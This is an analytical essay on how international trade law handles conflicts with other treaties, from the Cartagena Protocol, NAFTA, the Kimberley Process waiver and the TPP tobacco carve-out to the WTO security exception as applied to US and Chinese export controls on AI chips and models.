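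Governments have tried four ways of handling conflicts between trade rules and other policies. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, covers trade in genetically modified organisms, and its preamble has a kind of savings clause. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994, had a conflict clause for environmental treaties. The Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds from financing rebel armies, has a WTO waiver. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which twelve countries signed in 2016, has a carve-out for tobacco.

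| Device | Operative words | Whom it binds | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings clause (Cartagena Protocol) | No "change in the rights and obligations" under other agreements, but no intention "to subordinate this Protocol" | Parties to the protocol | Each state that joins |
| Conflict clause (NAFTA) | Listed obligations "shall prevail to the extent of the inconsistency" | Canada, Mexico and the United States | All three |
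| Waiver (Kimberley Process) | Suspends GATT rules for measures "necessary to prohibit" diamond trade with non-participants | All WTO members | Three-fourths of WTO members, though in practice none present may object |
| Carve-out (TPP) | A party "may elect to deny the benefits" of investor arbitration | The TPP's parties and their investors | All parties when they conclude the agreement, then only the regulating state |

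### When a treaty is silent

The default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) start from the position that treaties are equal. Pauwelyn (2001) quotes the jurist Charles Rousseau, who wrote in 1932 that norms resting on the agreement of states have equal legal value. The UN Charter is the main exception, since obligations under it override other treaties. Neither trade agreements nor treaties on the environment or dangerous technologies have such priority.

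Under Article 30 of the convention, the later of two treaties on the same subject prevails among states that have joined both. If one state has joined both and another has joined only one, the treaty they have in common governs between them. In the synthesiser case, the complaining partner has not joined the safety treaty, so WTO law governs its dispute with the banning state. The allies could not avoid this by wording the safety treaty differently, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it.

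The default rules are not much clearer among states that have joined both treaties. The later-treaty rule would favour the WTO agreements of 1994 over the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but the protocol's parties have amended it several times since, most recently to add HFCs. Lawyers also use the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one, which is not in Article 30. A biosafety treaty is more specific about modified organisms, while the SPS Agreement is more specific about trade restrictions that protect health, so each side in a dispute can invoke the maxim.

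There may be no conflict to resolve. On a narrow definition, two treaties conflict only if a state cannot obey both. A state whose safety treaty merely allows it to ban synthesisers can obey both treaties by not banning them, and its WTO obligations then apply in full. On this definition, a treaty that requires its members to impose a ban protects them better than one that leaves them free to decide. Other lawyers say a permission in one treaty can also conflict with a prohibition in another, since the permission would otherwise be worthless.

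Article 41 of the convention also lets some parties to a multilateral treaty change it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit the change. The change must not affect the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose, and the parties making it must normally notify the others. Pauwelyn argued that WTO obligations are largely promises between pairs of members, that two members can therefore change what they owe each other, and that a panel should accept the changed terms as a defence. On this view, the six states in the safety treaty could restrict synthesiser trade among themselves without fear of a WTO ruling against them.

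The WTO Appellate Body took a different view in *Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015). Peru charged an additional duty on imports of milk, maize, rice and sugar when world prices were low, and Guatemala complained. Peru argued that a free trade agreement the two countries had signed in 2011 allowed it to keep this system and prevailed over the WTO agreements in any conflict. The Appellate Body held that the WTO agreements have their own rules on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements, and that these "prevail over the general provisions of the Vienna Convention", including Article 41. The exception for regional agreements was little help to Peru because it is meant to let countries open trade further, and Peru wanted to keep a barrier.

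Peru had not ratified the free trade agreement, so it was not in force, and the Appellate Body arguably did not need to say so much about Article 41. A panel would probably still follow its reasoning. A clause in a safety treaty saying that the treaty prevails over the WTO agreements may therefore have little effect before a WTO panel, even between two states that both signed the treaty.

In the same ruling, the Appellate Body did not rule out a narrower option, in which a member agrees to give up its right to bring a WTO case, provided that it does so clearly. The parties to a safety treaty could promise not to bring WTO complaints about restrictions that the treaty requires. This would be safer than trying to rewrite the underlying obligations, but again it would not prevent a complaint from a non-party.

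### The Cartagena Protocol and its two recitals

More than 130 countries adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003. It governs the movement across borders of living modified organisms, such as seeds that companies have genetically engineered. Its main mechanism is advance informed agreement, which applies before the first shipment of an organism that someone will release into the importing country's environment:

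1. The exporter or its government notifies the importing state and describes the organism.
2. The importing state acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
3. It decides on the basis of a risk assessment, which it may require the exporter to carry out and pay for.
4. Within 270 days of the notice, it approves the import with or without conditions, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Silence does not count as consent.

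Article 11 sets a lighter procedure for crops intended for food, animal feed or processing. A government that approves such a crop at home must report the approval to an online clearing house within 15 days, and other countries then apply their own import laws. Grain exporters wanted this arrangement because bulk shipments mix harvests from many farms, and a notice for each modified variety would have been expensive.

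Articles 10 and 11 of the protocol both contain precautionary language. If scientific information about an organism's possible harm is insufficient, the resulting uncertainty "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. The wording resembles Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement but has fewer conditions. A state that refuses an import under the protocol does not have to treat the refusal as provisional or seek the missing information. If the exporting country asks for reconsideration in light of new evidence, the importing state must respond with reasons within 90 days. A refusal could therefore comply with the protocol and still breach the SPS Agreement, which is why negotiators argued over which treaty would prevail.

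The United States, Canada, Argentina and three other agricultural exporters wanted a savings clause to protect their WTO rights. The EU opposed one, fearing it would make the protocol subordinate to trade law. They compromised on three recitals in the preamble. The first recognises that trade and environment agreements should be "mutually supportive". The second, which the exporters wanted, says that the protocol does not imply a change in the parties' rights and obligations under existing agreements. The third, added for the EU, says that the second is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

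The compromise allowed the negotiations to finish but left open which treaty prevails. An exporter can rely on the second recital and an importer on the third, so a tribunal that gives both their full meaning has to apply the default rules. A preamble is also a weak place for such a clause because it guides interpretation but imposes no duties of its own. Negotiators who cannot agree on rank might reasonably accept this ambiguity if the alternative is no treaty, but they should expect the dispute to go to whichever tribunal has compulsory jurisdiction. For trade restrictions between WTO members, that is usually a WTO panel.

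### Why the panel would not apply the protocol

The EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety when it defended its handling of GM crops before the WTO. The EU was a party to the protocol, but the three complaining states were not. Argentina and Canada had signed it without ratifying, and the United States had not signed.

The EU could also ask the panel to read the SPS Agreement in light of the protocol, without arguing that the protocol overrode it. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel held in 2006 that "the parties" meant all parties to the treaty being interpreted, in this case every WTO member. Since some members had not joined the protocol, the panel was not required to take it into account.

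The panel gave two main reasons. The first was that states are bound only by treaties they have accepted, a principle that would be hard to reconcile with letting a treaty the United States had rejected affect the meaning of its WTO rights. The second was that if the reading varied with each country's other treaties, there would be a different SPS Agreement for each pair of disputing states. The panel said it could consult other treaties as evidence of what words ordinarily mean, much as it would a dictionary, but it did not find the protocol useful for this purpose.

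A legal blog post, *WTO and MEAs* (2007), calls the ruling ambivalent. The panel set a demanding condition for taking another treaty into account, but would give considerable effect to any treaty that met it. If a WTO provision allows more than one reading, a panel should choose the one "more in accord with other applicable rules of international law". This could have helped the EU with a vague term such as "insufficient" evidence.

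Hardly any treaty can meet the condition. Even the universally ratified Montreal Protocol would fail it on a literal reading, because Taiwan, a WTO member, cannot join. A study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to develop international law, warned in 2006 that the panel's approach would isolate multilateral treaties from one another. The panel would also have excluded the biosafety protocol under a narrower rule requiring only the four disputing governments to have joined. It expressly left open what it would do if all the disputing states had joined a treaty and all wanted it taken into account.

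In 2011, in a dispute over subsidies to Airbus, the Appellate Body was less categorical. It wrote of balancing respect for a member's other international obligations with a consistent reading of WTO law for all members, and it advised caution with agreements that some members had not joined. A state defending a precautionary restriction can cite this passage, but depending on it would be unwise against a complainant that deliberately stayed out of the treaty.

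### NAFTA's list of environmental treaties

Under Article 103, NAFTA prevailed over other agreements unless NAFTA itself provided otherwise. Article 104 made an exception for the "specific trade obligations" in three environmental treaties: the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), the Montreal Protocol and, once all three NAFTA countries had joined it, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The exception also covered two bilateral agreements listed in an annex.

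To rely on this priority, a government that could comply with the environmental treaty by several "equally effective and reasonably available means" had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA. This resembles the WTO's necessity test but is easier for a regulating state to satisfy, because a tribunal would compare ways of carrying out the environmental treaty without asking whether the obligation was necessary or its science sound. That is a large advantage for a precautionary restriction, since the states have already settled the scientific question among themselves by listing the treaty.

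When a dispute arose under both NAFTA and WTO rules, the complaining government could normally choose where to bring it. But if the responding government claimed that Article 104 covered its measure, it could insist that a NAFTA panel hear the case, and that panel would have to apply the conflict clause.

Article 104 came up in an investment claim, *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000). S.D. Myers, an Ohio company, wanted to import waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, from Canada and destroy it in the United States. Canada banned PCB exports in November 1995, citing the Basel Convention among other grounds. The United States had not ratified the convention, so Article 104 did not yet cover it. The tribunal added that the clause would not necessarily have saved the ban, since Canada would have had to choose the means least inconsistent with NAFTA. It found that Canada had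 largely wanted to protect its own waste disposal industry and held Canada liable.

The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, has a differently worded clause. It was not in the text signed in 2018, and the three governments added it as Article 1.3 in December 2019, according to Canada Treaty Series' *Protocol of Amendment to the Agreement between Canada, the United States* (2020). Under this clause, a party's USMCA obligations "shall not preclude" a particular measure to comply with a listed treaty, provided that the measure's primary purpose is not "to impose a disguised restriction on trade". Unlike NAFTA's clause, it does not provide that environmental treaties prevail or require the least inconsistent means.

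| Feature | NAFTA Article 104 | USMCA Article 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties listed | CITES, Montreal Protocol, Basel Convention, two bilateral agreements | CITES, Montreal Protocol and five others, on ship pollution, wetlands, Antarctic marine life, whaling and tuna |
| Condition | Least inconsistent of the equally effective means | Primary purpose is not disguised protection |
| Later amendments to listed treaties | Covered only if the three governments agreed in writing | Covered automatically for a party that has joined them |

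The newer condition looks easier to meet for a government with a real safety purpose, because it does not have to show that it considered every milder means of compliance. Canada's PCB ban would probably have failed under either version, given what the tribunal found about its purpose.

The automatic coverage of amendments is the more useful change for a treaty on an emerging technology. NAFTA named the Montreal Protocol as amended in June 1990, so it gave no automatic priority to controls agreed later. Under the USMCA, a party that has ratified the amendment on HFCs can also rely on the clause for HFC controls. A synthesiser treaty would need to update its list of dangerous machines frequently, and a clause tied to the original list would soon be out of date. However, automatic coverage means that trade partners accept in advance whatever the treaty's members later decide to restrict.

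Both clauses cover only measures taken to comply with an obligation under a listed treaty, so they do not help a government that goes further than the treaty requires. They also do not bind other WTO members. Even one of the three countries might avoid the newer clause, USMCA Article 1.3, by taking its complaint to the WTO, because the USMCA lets the complaining government choose the forum and the clause refers only to obligations "under this Agreement". After *Peru – Agricultural Products*, a WTO panel seems unlikely to give the clause much effect.

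### The waiver for conflict diamonds

Rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and elsewhere in Africa paid for weapons by selling rough diamonds. In November 2002 governments adopted the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme, under which participants allow rough diamonds across their borders only with a certificate that the stones do not finance such rebels. Participants also do not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. The scheme is not a treaty. Feichtner (2008) points out in *The Waiver Power of the WTO* that its text uses "should" for these commitments, and that each participant gives the rules force through its own legislation.

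Most lawyers who wrote about the diamond trade bans thought that GATT's exceptions already justified them, but Feichtner was less sure. The exception for duties under the UN Charter requires a binding obligation, and the UN had only endorsed the scheme. The public morals exception fits better, but a peaceful country outside the scheme cannot prove by other means that its diamonds are conflict-free, and this could be unjustifiable discrimination under the chapeau. The chemical weapons rules have the same weakness.

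Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver on 11 November 2002, six days after governments adopted the scheme. WTO members granted it on 15 May 2003 and backdated it to 1 January, when the scheme began. The waiver suspends the MFN rule, the ban on quantitative restrictions and the rule against applying such restrictions selectively. It covers only bans on trade with non-participants, because the governments assumed that the certificate rules among participants were lawful. The waiver applies to the members that requested it and any other member that notifies the WTO that it wants to be covered.

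The EU and Switzerland believed they did not need the waiver, but both signed up to it. According to its preamble, members granted it for legal certainty, without prejudging whether the bans were lawful anyway. Without such a statement, requesting a waiver could look like admitting that the measure is illegal. The United States wanted the certainty too. Its diamond law could take effect only once the president certified that a WTO waiver or a binding UN Security Council decision was in force, according to President Bush's letter in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003).

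| Decision | Waiver runs until |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2003 | 31 December 2006 |
| 15 December 2006 | 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2018 |
| 26 July 2018 | 31 December 2024 |
| 16 December 2024 | 31 December 2030 |

A WTO document (2020) lists the 2018 renewal among other waivers, and the meeting agenda reproduced in Kanth's *WTO* (2025) gives the current expiry date. Renewal has become almost routine. In December 2024, the request was on the agenda with five waivers for updating customs classification codes, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

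Of the four devices, only a waiver protects a state against WTO complaints from countries outside its restrictive scheme, and that protection is incomplete. An affected country may ask for consultations and then take the matter to the General Council. It may also start a dispute on the ground that the bans deprive it of benefits it could expect under GATT, even if they comply fully with the waiver. If it won on that ground, the participants would not have to lift the bans but would be expected to offer some adjustment, such as compensation. Panels and the Appellate Body have also said that they read waivers narrowly.

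The diamond waiver also depends on how well the Kimberley Process works. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels against legitimate governments, so it does not cover diamonds that a government sells to fund an invasion. Russia, the world's largest producer by volume, belongs to the scheme. In November 2025 it blocked discussion of its diamond sales for the fourth year in a row, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement following the 22nd Kimberley Process Plenary on conflict diamonds* (2025). African producers proposed a wider definition, but Canada, the EU, the United Kingdom and others blocked it because it still did not address Russia, according to The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds*.

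The EU and the G7 countries responded by banning Russian diamonds outside the scheme, according to *Kimberley Process* (2024), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The waiver does not cover this ban because it covers only bans on non-participants. Governments that tie a waiver to another body's rules should expect the same problem if that body decides by consensus and a member becomes the source of the danger.

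### How WTO members vote on waivers, interpretations and amendments

On paper, Article IX of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (1994) lets members waive an obligation "in exceptional circumstances" without unanimity. They first seek consensus for up to 90 days. If they do not reach it, three-fourths of all members, or 125 of 166, can grant the waiver. The decision must state the exceptional circumstances, the conditions and an end date, and members must annually review any waiver that lasts more than a year. Feichtner found that, in practice, the requirement of exceptional circumstances had never limited what members could waive.

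In November 1995, however, members agreed to seek consensus on waivers and to vote only if that failed, and they have decided by consensus since. Consensus exists if no member present formally objects, so one government can hold up a waiver unless others are willing to vote. In December 2002, the United States held up a waiver that would help poor countries import generic medicines, because it wanted to limit the diseases covered. Members adopted the same text eight months later, with an agreed statement by the chairman. Members disagree about whether to vote more often. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, records Australia's argument that voting is already the lawful fallback, while India and the African Group want to preserve consensus.

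The diamond waiver passed easily because participants accounted for the vast majority of the trade, so few governments had a reason to object. A waiver for the synthesiser treaty would be harder to obtain if a non-party had a large industry making the machines. That government could object at the meeting, and the treaty's members would then have to be willing to call a vote and able to win 125 votes. If they won, they would still have to seek a renewal before the waiver expired, and by then more countries might be exporting the machines.

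Members can also adopt an authoritative interpretation, which settles what a WTO provision means for all members and has no end date. This too takes three-fourths of the members, acting on a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement. Feichtner reports that they had never adopted one by 2008, and Naidu notes that the United States has recently proposed one on the security exception. Members may not use this power to undermine the rules on amendment. They could probably declare that the "conditions" compared under the chapeau include a country's safeguards against dangerous DNA orders, since that explains an existing word. Declaring that the MFN rule does not apply to synthesisers would change the rule, which requires an amendment.

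An amendment to the MFN rule in GATT Article I must be accepted by all members, so any one of them can block it. Amendments to most other GATT articles must be accepted by two-thirds, or 111 members, but a change to rights and obligations then binds only the members that accept it. A new general exception for treaties on catastrophic risks could therefore enter into force without binding a government that rejected it. Amendments are also slow. Members adopted one in December 2005 to make the generic medicines waiver permanent, and an extension of the deadline for accepting it was still on the General Council's agenda in December 2025.

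### The TPP's tobacco carve-out

Many trade and investment agreements let a foreign company sue a government directly before arbitrators. Philip Morris used such agreements to challenge Uruguay's cigarette warnings in 2010 and Australia's plain packaging law in 2011. It lost both cases, but they lasted for years, and health campaigners worried that the expense would deter poorer countries from passing similar laws. Malaysia proposed excluding tobacco control from the entire TPP, but the negotiators agreed on a narrower exclusion.

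Article 29.5 lets a government "elect to deny the benefits" of investor arbitration for claims against its tobacco control measures. It can do this in advance or after a company has sued, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. As with any carve-out, the parties can then dispute only whether the measure fits the definition, which covers, among other things, the production, sale, packaging, advertising and use of manufactured tobacco products. The definition excludes measures on tobacco leaf that is not yet in a manufacturer's possession.

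The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017, but the other eleven countries kept the clause in the successor agreement that took effect in December 2018. All the parties had to agree to the clause, but each government can now invoke it without asking anyone, so it is quicker to use than a waiver. It also does not expire.

The clause's main gap is that governments can still sue one another, both under the TPP and at the WTO. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged Australia's plain packaging at the WTO, and Australia did not finally win until 2020. A company may also be able to use a different investment agreement. Philip Morris sued Australia under a 1993 treaty with Hong Kong after moving its Australian business under a Hong Kong company. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015, but only because Philip Morris could already foresee the dispute when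 it made the move.

Some critics feared that singling out tobacco would weaken the position of governments that regulate other dangerous products. A company that makes alcohol or pesticides can argue that negotiators, by writing a special clause for tobacco, meant to leave its own right to sue intact. The TPP's investment chapter partly addresses this concern, since under it non-discriminatory measures to protect health amount to expropriation only in rare circumstances. But a government has to argue that point before the arbitrators, which the tobacco clause lets it avoid for tobacco measures.

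Tobacco was also unusually easy to carve out. Its harm is beyond scientific dispute, most countries had already joined a treaty to reduce smoking, and cigarettes are easy to define. A carve-out for DNA synthesisers would last longer if it defined the machines by what they can do, such as printing DNA above a certain length, rather than by their present design. If a state closed a foreign-owned synthesiser factory on its territory, the carve-out would protect it from the owner's claim for compensation. But if the carve-out covered only investor claims, as the tobacco clause does, the owner's home government could still challenge the state's ban on synthesiser imports.

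## Export controls on AI chips and the security exception

Any WTO member can invoke the security exception in GATT Article XXI without the consent of other governments, which waivers, conflict clauses and carve-outs all require. The exception also has no necessity test or chapeau. The United States relies on it to defend the controls it has placed since October 2022 on exports of advanced chips to China. Companies use these chips to train and run AI systems, and the US government fears that China's armed forces will do the same. The controls are precautionary because officials can block a sale without evidence that the particular buyer would misuse the chips.

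### The categories of Article XXI

Governments wrote the security exception in 1947, and the WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain close copies of it. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets it take any action that it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action falls into one of three categories. Paragraph (c) also lets it act to meet its duties under the UN Charter.

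| Provision | What the action must concern |
|---|---|
| (b)(i) | Fissionable materials, or the materials from which they are derived |
| (b)(ii) | Traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, or in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" |
| (b)(iii) | Nothing in particular, but the government must act "in time of war or other emergency in international relations" |
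| (c) | Obligations under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security |

Fissionable materials, such as uranium and plutonium, were an emerging technology in 1947. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on Japan two years earlier, and the first nuclear plant to supply a power grid did not open until 1954. The category works almost like a carve-out, because a government that bans uranium exports does not have to show that the buyer is an army or that there is an emergency. The clause is still strictly a defence, since the government must consider the ban necessary for its security. But once everyone agrees that the goods are fissionable, little remains to dispute.

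Negotiators have hardly updated this category since. The 1994 services agreement added fusionable materials. The *2025 2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA Appendix Chapter 14* (2025), which revises the trade agreement among South-East Asian countries, still begins its list with fissionable materials. A government that wants to restrict AI chips or DNA synthesisers therefore has to fit them into one of the other categories.

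### Panel rulings from 2019 to 2022

No WTO panel ruled on the exception until 2019. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after it seized Crimea, and Ukraine complained. Russia argued that each government alone decides what its security requires, so the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, which took part as a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said that it had no legal criteria by which to judge the matter. The panel rejected both arguments and divided the decision between itself and the government:

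1. The panel decides, on the facts, whether there is a war or other emergency in international relations and whether the government acted during it.
2. The government defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them.
3. The government decides whether its measure is necessary, but the measure must be plausible as a way of protecting those interests.

*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019) reproduces a passage in which the panel wanted to stop governments from escaping their commitments by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, or from a breakdown of law and public order, the more the government has to explain about the interests at stake.

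Russia won even though it said very little, because its conflict with Ukraine was obvious. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the ruling, finds clear economic motives for the transit restrictions and doubts that they were plausible as security measures. The test may therefore have allowed a partly commercial measure. The analysis leaves open whether a panel would require a government to say more in a dispute far from war.

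Later panels demanded more. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari television network whose broadcasts a Saudi company was pirating. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. It excused the measures that kept the network from hiring lawyers in Saudi Arabia. But it found no plausible link between fighting terrorism and refusing to prosecute the pirates, who were also harming companies from other countries.

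The United States lost two sets of rulings in December 2022, one on its steel and aluminium tariffs and the other on its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panels found no emergency in either case. The Hong Kong panel said that an emergency had to be "of the utmost gravity", with relations at or near breakdown, and that the dispute over human rights in Hong Kong had not reached that point. The steel panel held that general concerns about military supplies were not enough.

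| Ruling | Outcome of the security defence | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit restrictions (2019) | Succeeded | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatari broadcasts (2020) | Succeeded on access to lawyers, failed on prosecution | No; Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two governments later ended the dispute |
| US steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | Failed | No; the United States appealed |
| US labelling of Hong Kong goods (2022) | Failed | No; the United States appealed |

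WTO members adopted the first report on 26 April 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Appeals blocked adoption of the others because the Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals. The only security ruling with legal effect is therefore one that the government invoking the exception won. Later panels may use the reasoning in the unadopted reports. No panel has yet applied any category except war or emergency.

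### China's complaint about the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Its October 2022 rule restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. It also limited how Americans could help Chinese chip production. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so a company in another country may need a US licence to ship its own chips to China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

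China requested consultations at the WTO on 12 December 2022, in a dispute known as DS615. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the provisions that China invoked. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, sets out the arguments behind them:

- The United States treats exports to China worse than like exports to other members, contrary to the MFN rule in GATT Article I.
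- Its licences restrict exports, contrary to Article XI. They therefore also breach the WTO's agreement on investment measures, which incorporates that article.
- It told certain chip companies about the new licence requirements before publishing them, and it does not apply its rules uniformly and impartially, contrary to Article X.
- It prevents patent owners from selling or licensing their patents, contrary to the intellectual property agreement.
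- It administers its limits on Americans' activities unreasonably, contrary to GATS.

China has amended the request three times, in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025. The last amendment followed a new round of US controls in December 2024. In it, China complained that BIS presumed it would approve licences for other countries, and that BIS required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

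The United States agreed to consultations but said in January 2023 that national security questions are "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. The United States let Taiwan join the consultations as a major chip supplier and refused Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. China could have asked for a panel from 60 days after its first request for consultations, but it had not done so when Jaffe wrote in 2026, and USTR lists the dispute as pending.

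China has reasons not to pursue the dispute further. The United States could block a ruling by appealing, and a narrow reading of the security exception would also limit China's own export controls. As a third party in the Russian case, China urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and to respect each member's discretion over its own security.

### Whether the controls breach GATT

Jaffe considers it a close call whether the controls breach GATT, mainly because no panel has decided the question. Governments avoided it as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required export licences for some destinations and not for others. Cuba's delegate replied that the security exception overrode the MFN rule, so the MFN question needed no answer. The members agreed and rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. In 2019 South Korea challenged Japan's controls on chemicals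 used to make chips, but it withdrew the complaint in 2023 before a panel ruled.

Jaffe also points out that the United States, the EU and Japan did not claim a breach of the MFN rule when they successfully challenged China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. He takes this as a sign that governments do not think the rule suits export controls. That inference seems weak, because China's quotas applied to every destination, so there was no discrimination between countries to complain about, whereas the chip controls single out China.

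The case under Article XI is stronger, because the article expressly forbids restrictions "made effective through" export licences. The United States could answer that this covers only licences that share out a quota, not those that screen buyers. But in 1999 a panel in a case about Indian import licences ruled that any discretionary licensing system is a restriction, because officials may refuse some of the trade. That panel relied on the 1988 ruling on Japanese chips, which found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were themselves a restriction.

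The panel that ruled against China's restrictions on raw materials gave the United States a possible defence. It reasoned that a licence that only carries out a measure justified by another provision, such as the security exception in Article XXI, does not breach Article XI unless the licence adds restrictions of its own, for instance by giving officials unlimited discretion. On that reasoning, whether there is a breach depends largely on whether the security exception applies.

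WTO members seem to treat security controls as restrictions that need a justification. In 2012 they decided that each member must report all its quantitative restrictions and give a WTO justification for each. The WTO's guide to Article XI lists the security exception among the possible justifications. It also says that restrictions under other treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, need a WTO justification. Jaffe knows of no US notification covering the chip controls.

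A panel would therefore probably find a breach, at least of Article XI. The small number of cases shows that governments have been reluctant to litigate over security, not that they agree such controls are lawful.

### Civilian chips and military buyers

The emergency category is a poor fit for the chip controls. The United States would have to show that its relations with China were at or near breakdown, but the two countries continue to trade and negotiate. In November 2025, the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in return China agreed to ease its controls on critical minerals. A government that bargains over its security measures will find it hard to persuade a panel that the situation is of the utmost gravity.

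Jaffe thinks the United States would do better under the category for military supply, which does not require an emergency. But the chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A data centre used to recommend films could also help design weapons. In 1949, when the United States justified its licences by the military potential of the goods, Czechoslovakia replied that "practically everything" could contribute to war, so on the American view the exception would cover most peacetime industry.

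Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, argue that this category is the right one for export controls in peacetime, although it is out of date. They read it as containing a "purpose test", under which a government must prove that the goods it restricts are traded for military use. They doubt that the test would stop every abuse, because the government judges for itself what is necessary and can withhold, under paragraph (a), the intelligence that would identify the buyers. A panel would then have to accept weaker proof, which would help governments with protectionist motives as well as honest ones.

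In 2021 the lawyer Kentaro Ikeda proposed a test that is easier for the United States to meet, and Jaffe finds it persuasive. A panel would consider how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and specialised they are, and whether the country restricting them is involved in military tension. Chips built to military specifications could count as implements of war. Ordinary high-performance chips would qualify only if armed forces were likely to obtain them. Jaffe cites a Reuters report from January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought chips from the American designer Nvidia despite the controls.

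The choice between these tests could decide the case. A strict purpose test would protect a refusal to sell to an army laboratory but would hardly protect a rule covering every buyer in China, since most are civilian. Ikeda's test could cover the broader rule, because a civilian company might pass the chips on to the military. The text gives some support to both tests. Its reference to the purpose of the trade suggests that possible diversion is not enough, but it also covers goods that supply a military "indirectly".

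China argues that the real aim of the US controls is commercial. It quotes the US export control statute, which refers to maintaining American "leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It also says US lists cover about 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements. US officials have also stated military aims. When BIS tightened the controls in 2024, its head of enforcement said they would impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction programmes and its ability to repress human rights.

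More recent US policy complicates that explanation. The Commerce Department has cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers, and the chips travel from Taiwan through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter citing The New York Times. China could ask why paying a tariff makes a dangerous chip acceptable. The United States could reply that it assessed the H200's risk and found it tolerable, and that the exception does not oblige a government to restrict everything that might help a foreign army. That reply would be more convincing if the government had published its assessment.

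Jaffe concludes that the defence is somewhere between likely to succeed and a close call. That seems fair as long as the United States can show that Chinese armed forces seek the particular chips it restricts. The 2019 plausibility standard is low, and no panel has yet rejected a government's account of its essential security interests. The defence would be weaker for chips that the United States restricts mainly to keep its companies ahead.

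### Newer controls in the United States, China and Taiwan

Chinese AI companies could avoid the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries instead of importing chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could greatly affect civilian companies. The Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

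This rule could lead a different country to bring a complaint. If BIS blocks chips for a data centre in a friendly country, that country loses the trade even though it has no military quarrel with the United States. To use the military supply category, the United States would have to show that the data centre's Chinese customers pass the benefit on to an army. The word "indirectly" may cover this, and the services agreement has a parallel exception for services that supply a military establishment. But each extra step between the chip and the army makes the purpose of the trade harder to prove.

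China has proposed its own controls. Its draft of 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

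WTO rules may affect these controls less than the American ones, because China would restrict AI models rather than chips. GATT Article XI covers products, and a trained model file may not be one. GATS mainly governs how a country admits foreign services and has no general ban on restricting service exports. China argues in DS615 that the United States wrongly prevents owners from licensing their patents, and a trading partner could use the same argument against China's list. But companies usually protect models through secrecy or copyright, so the patent rule would cover little of China's list. A government that restricts models may therefore need the security exception less often than one that restricts chips.

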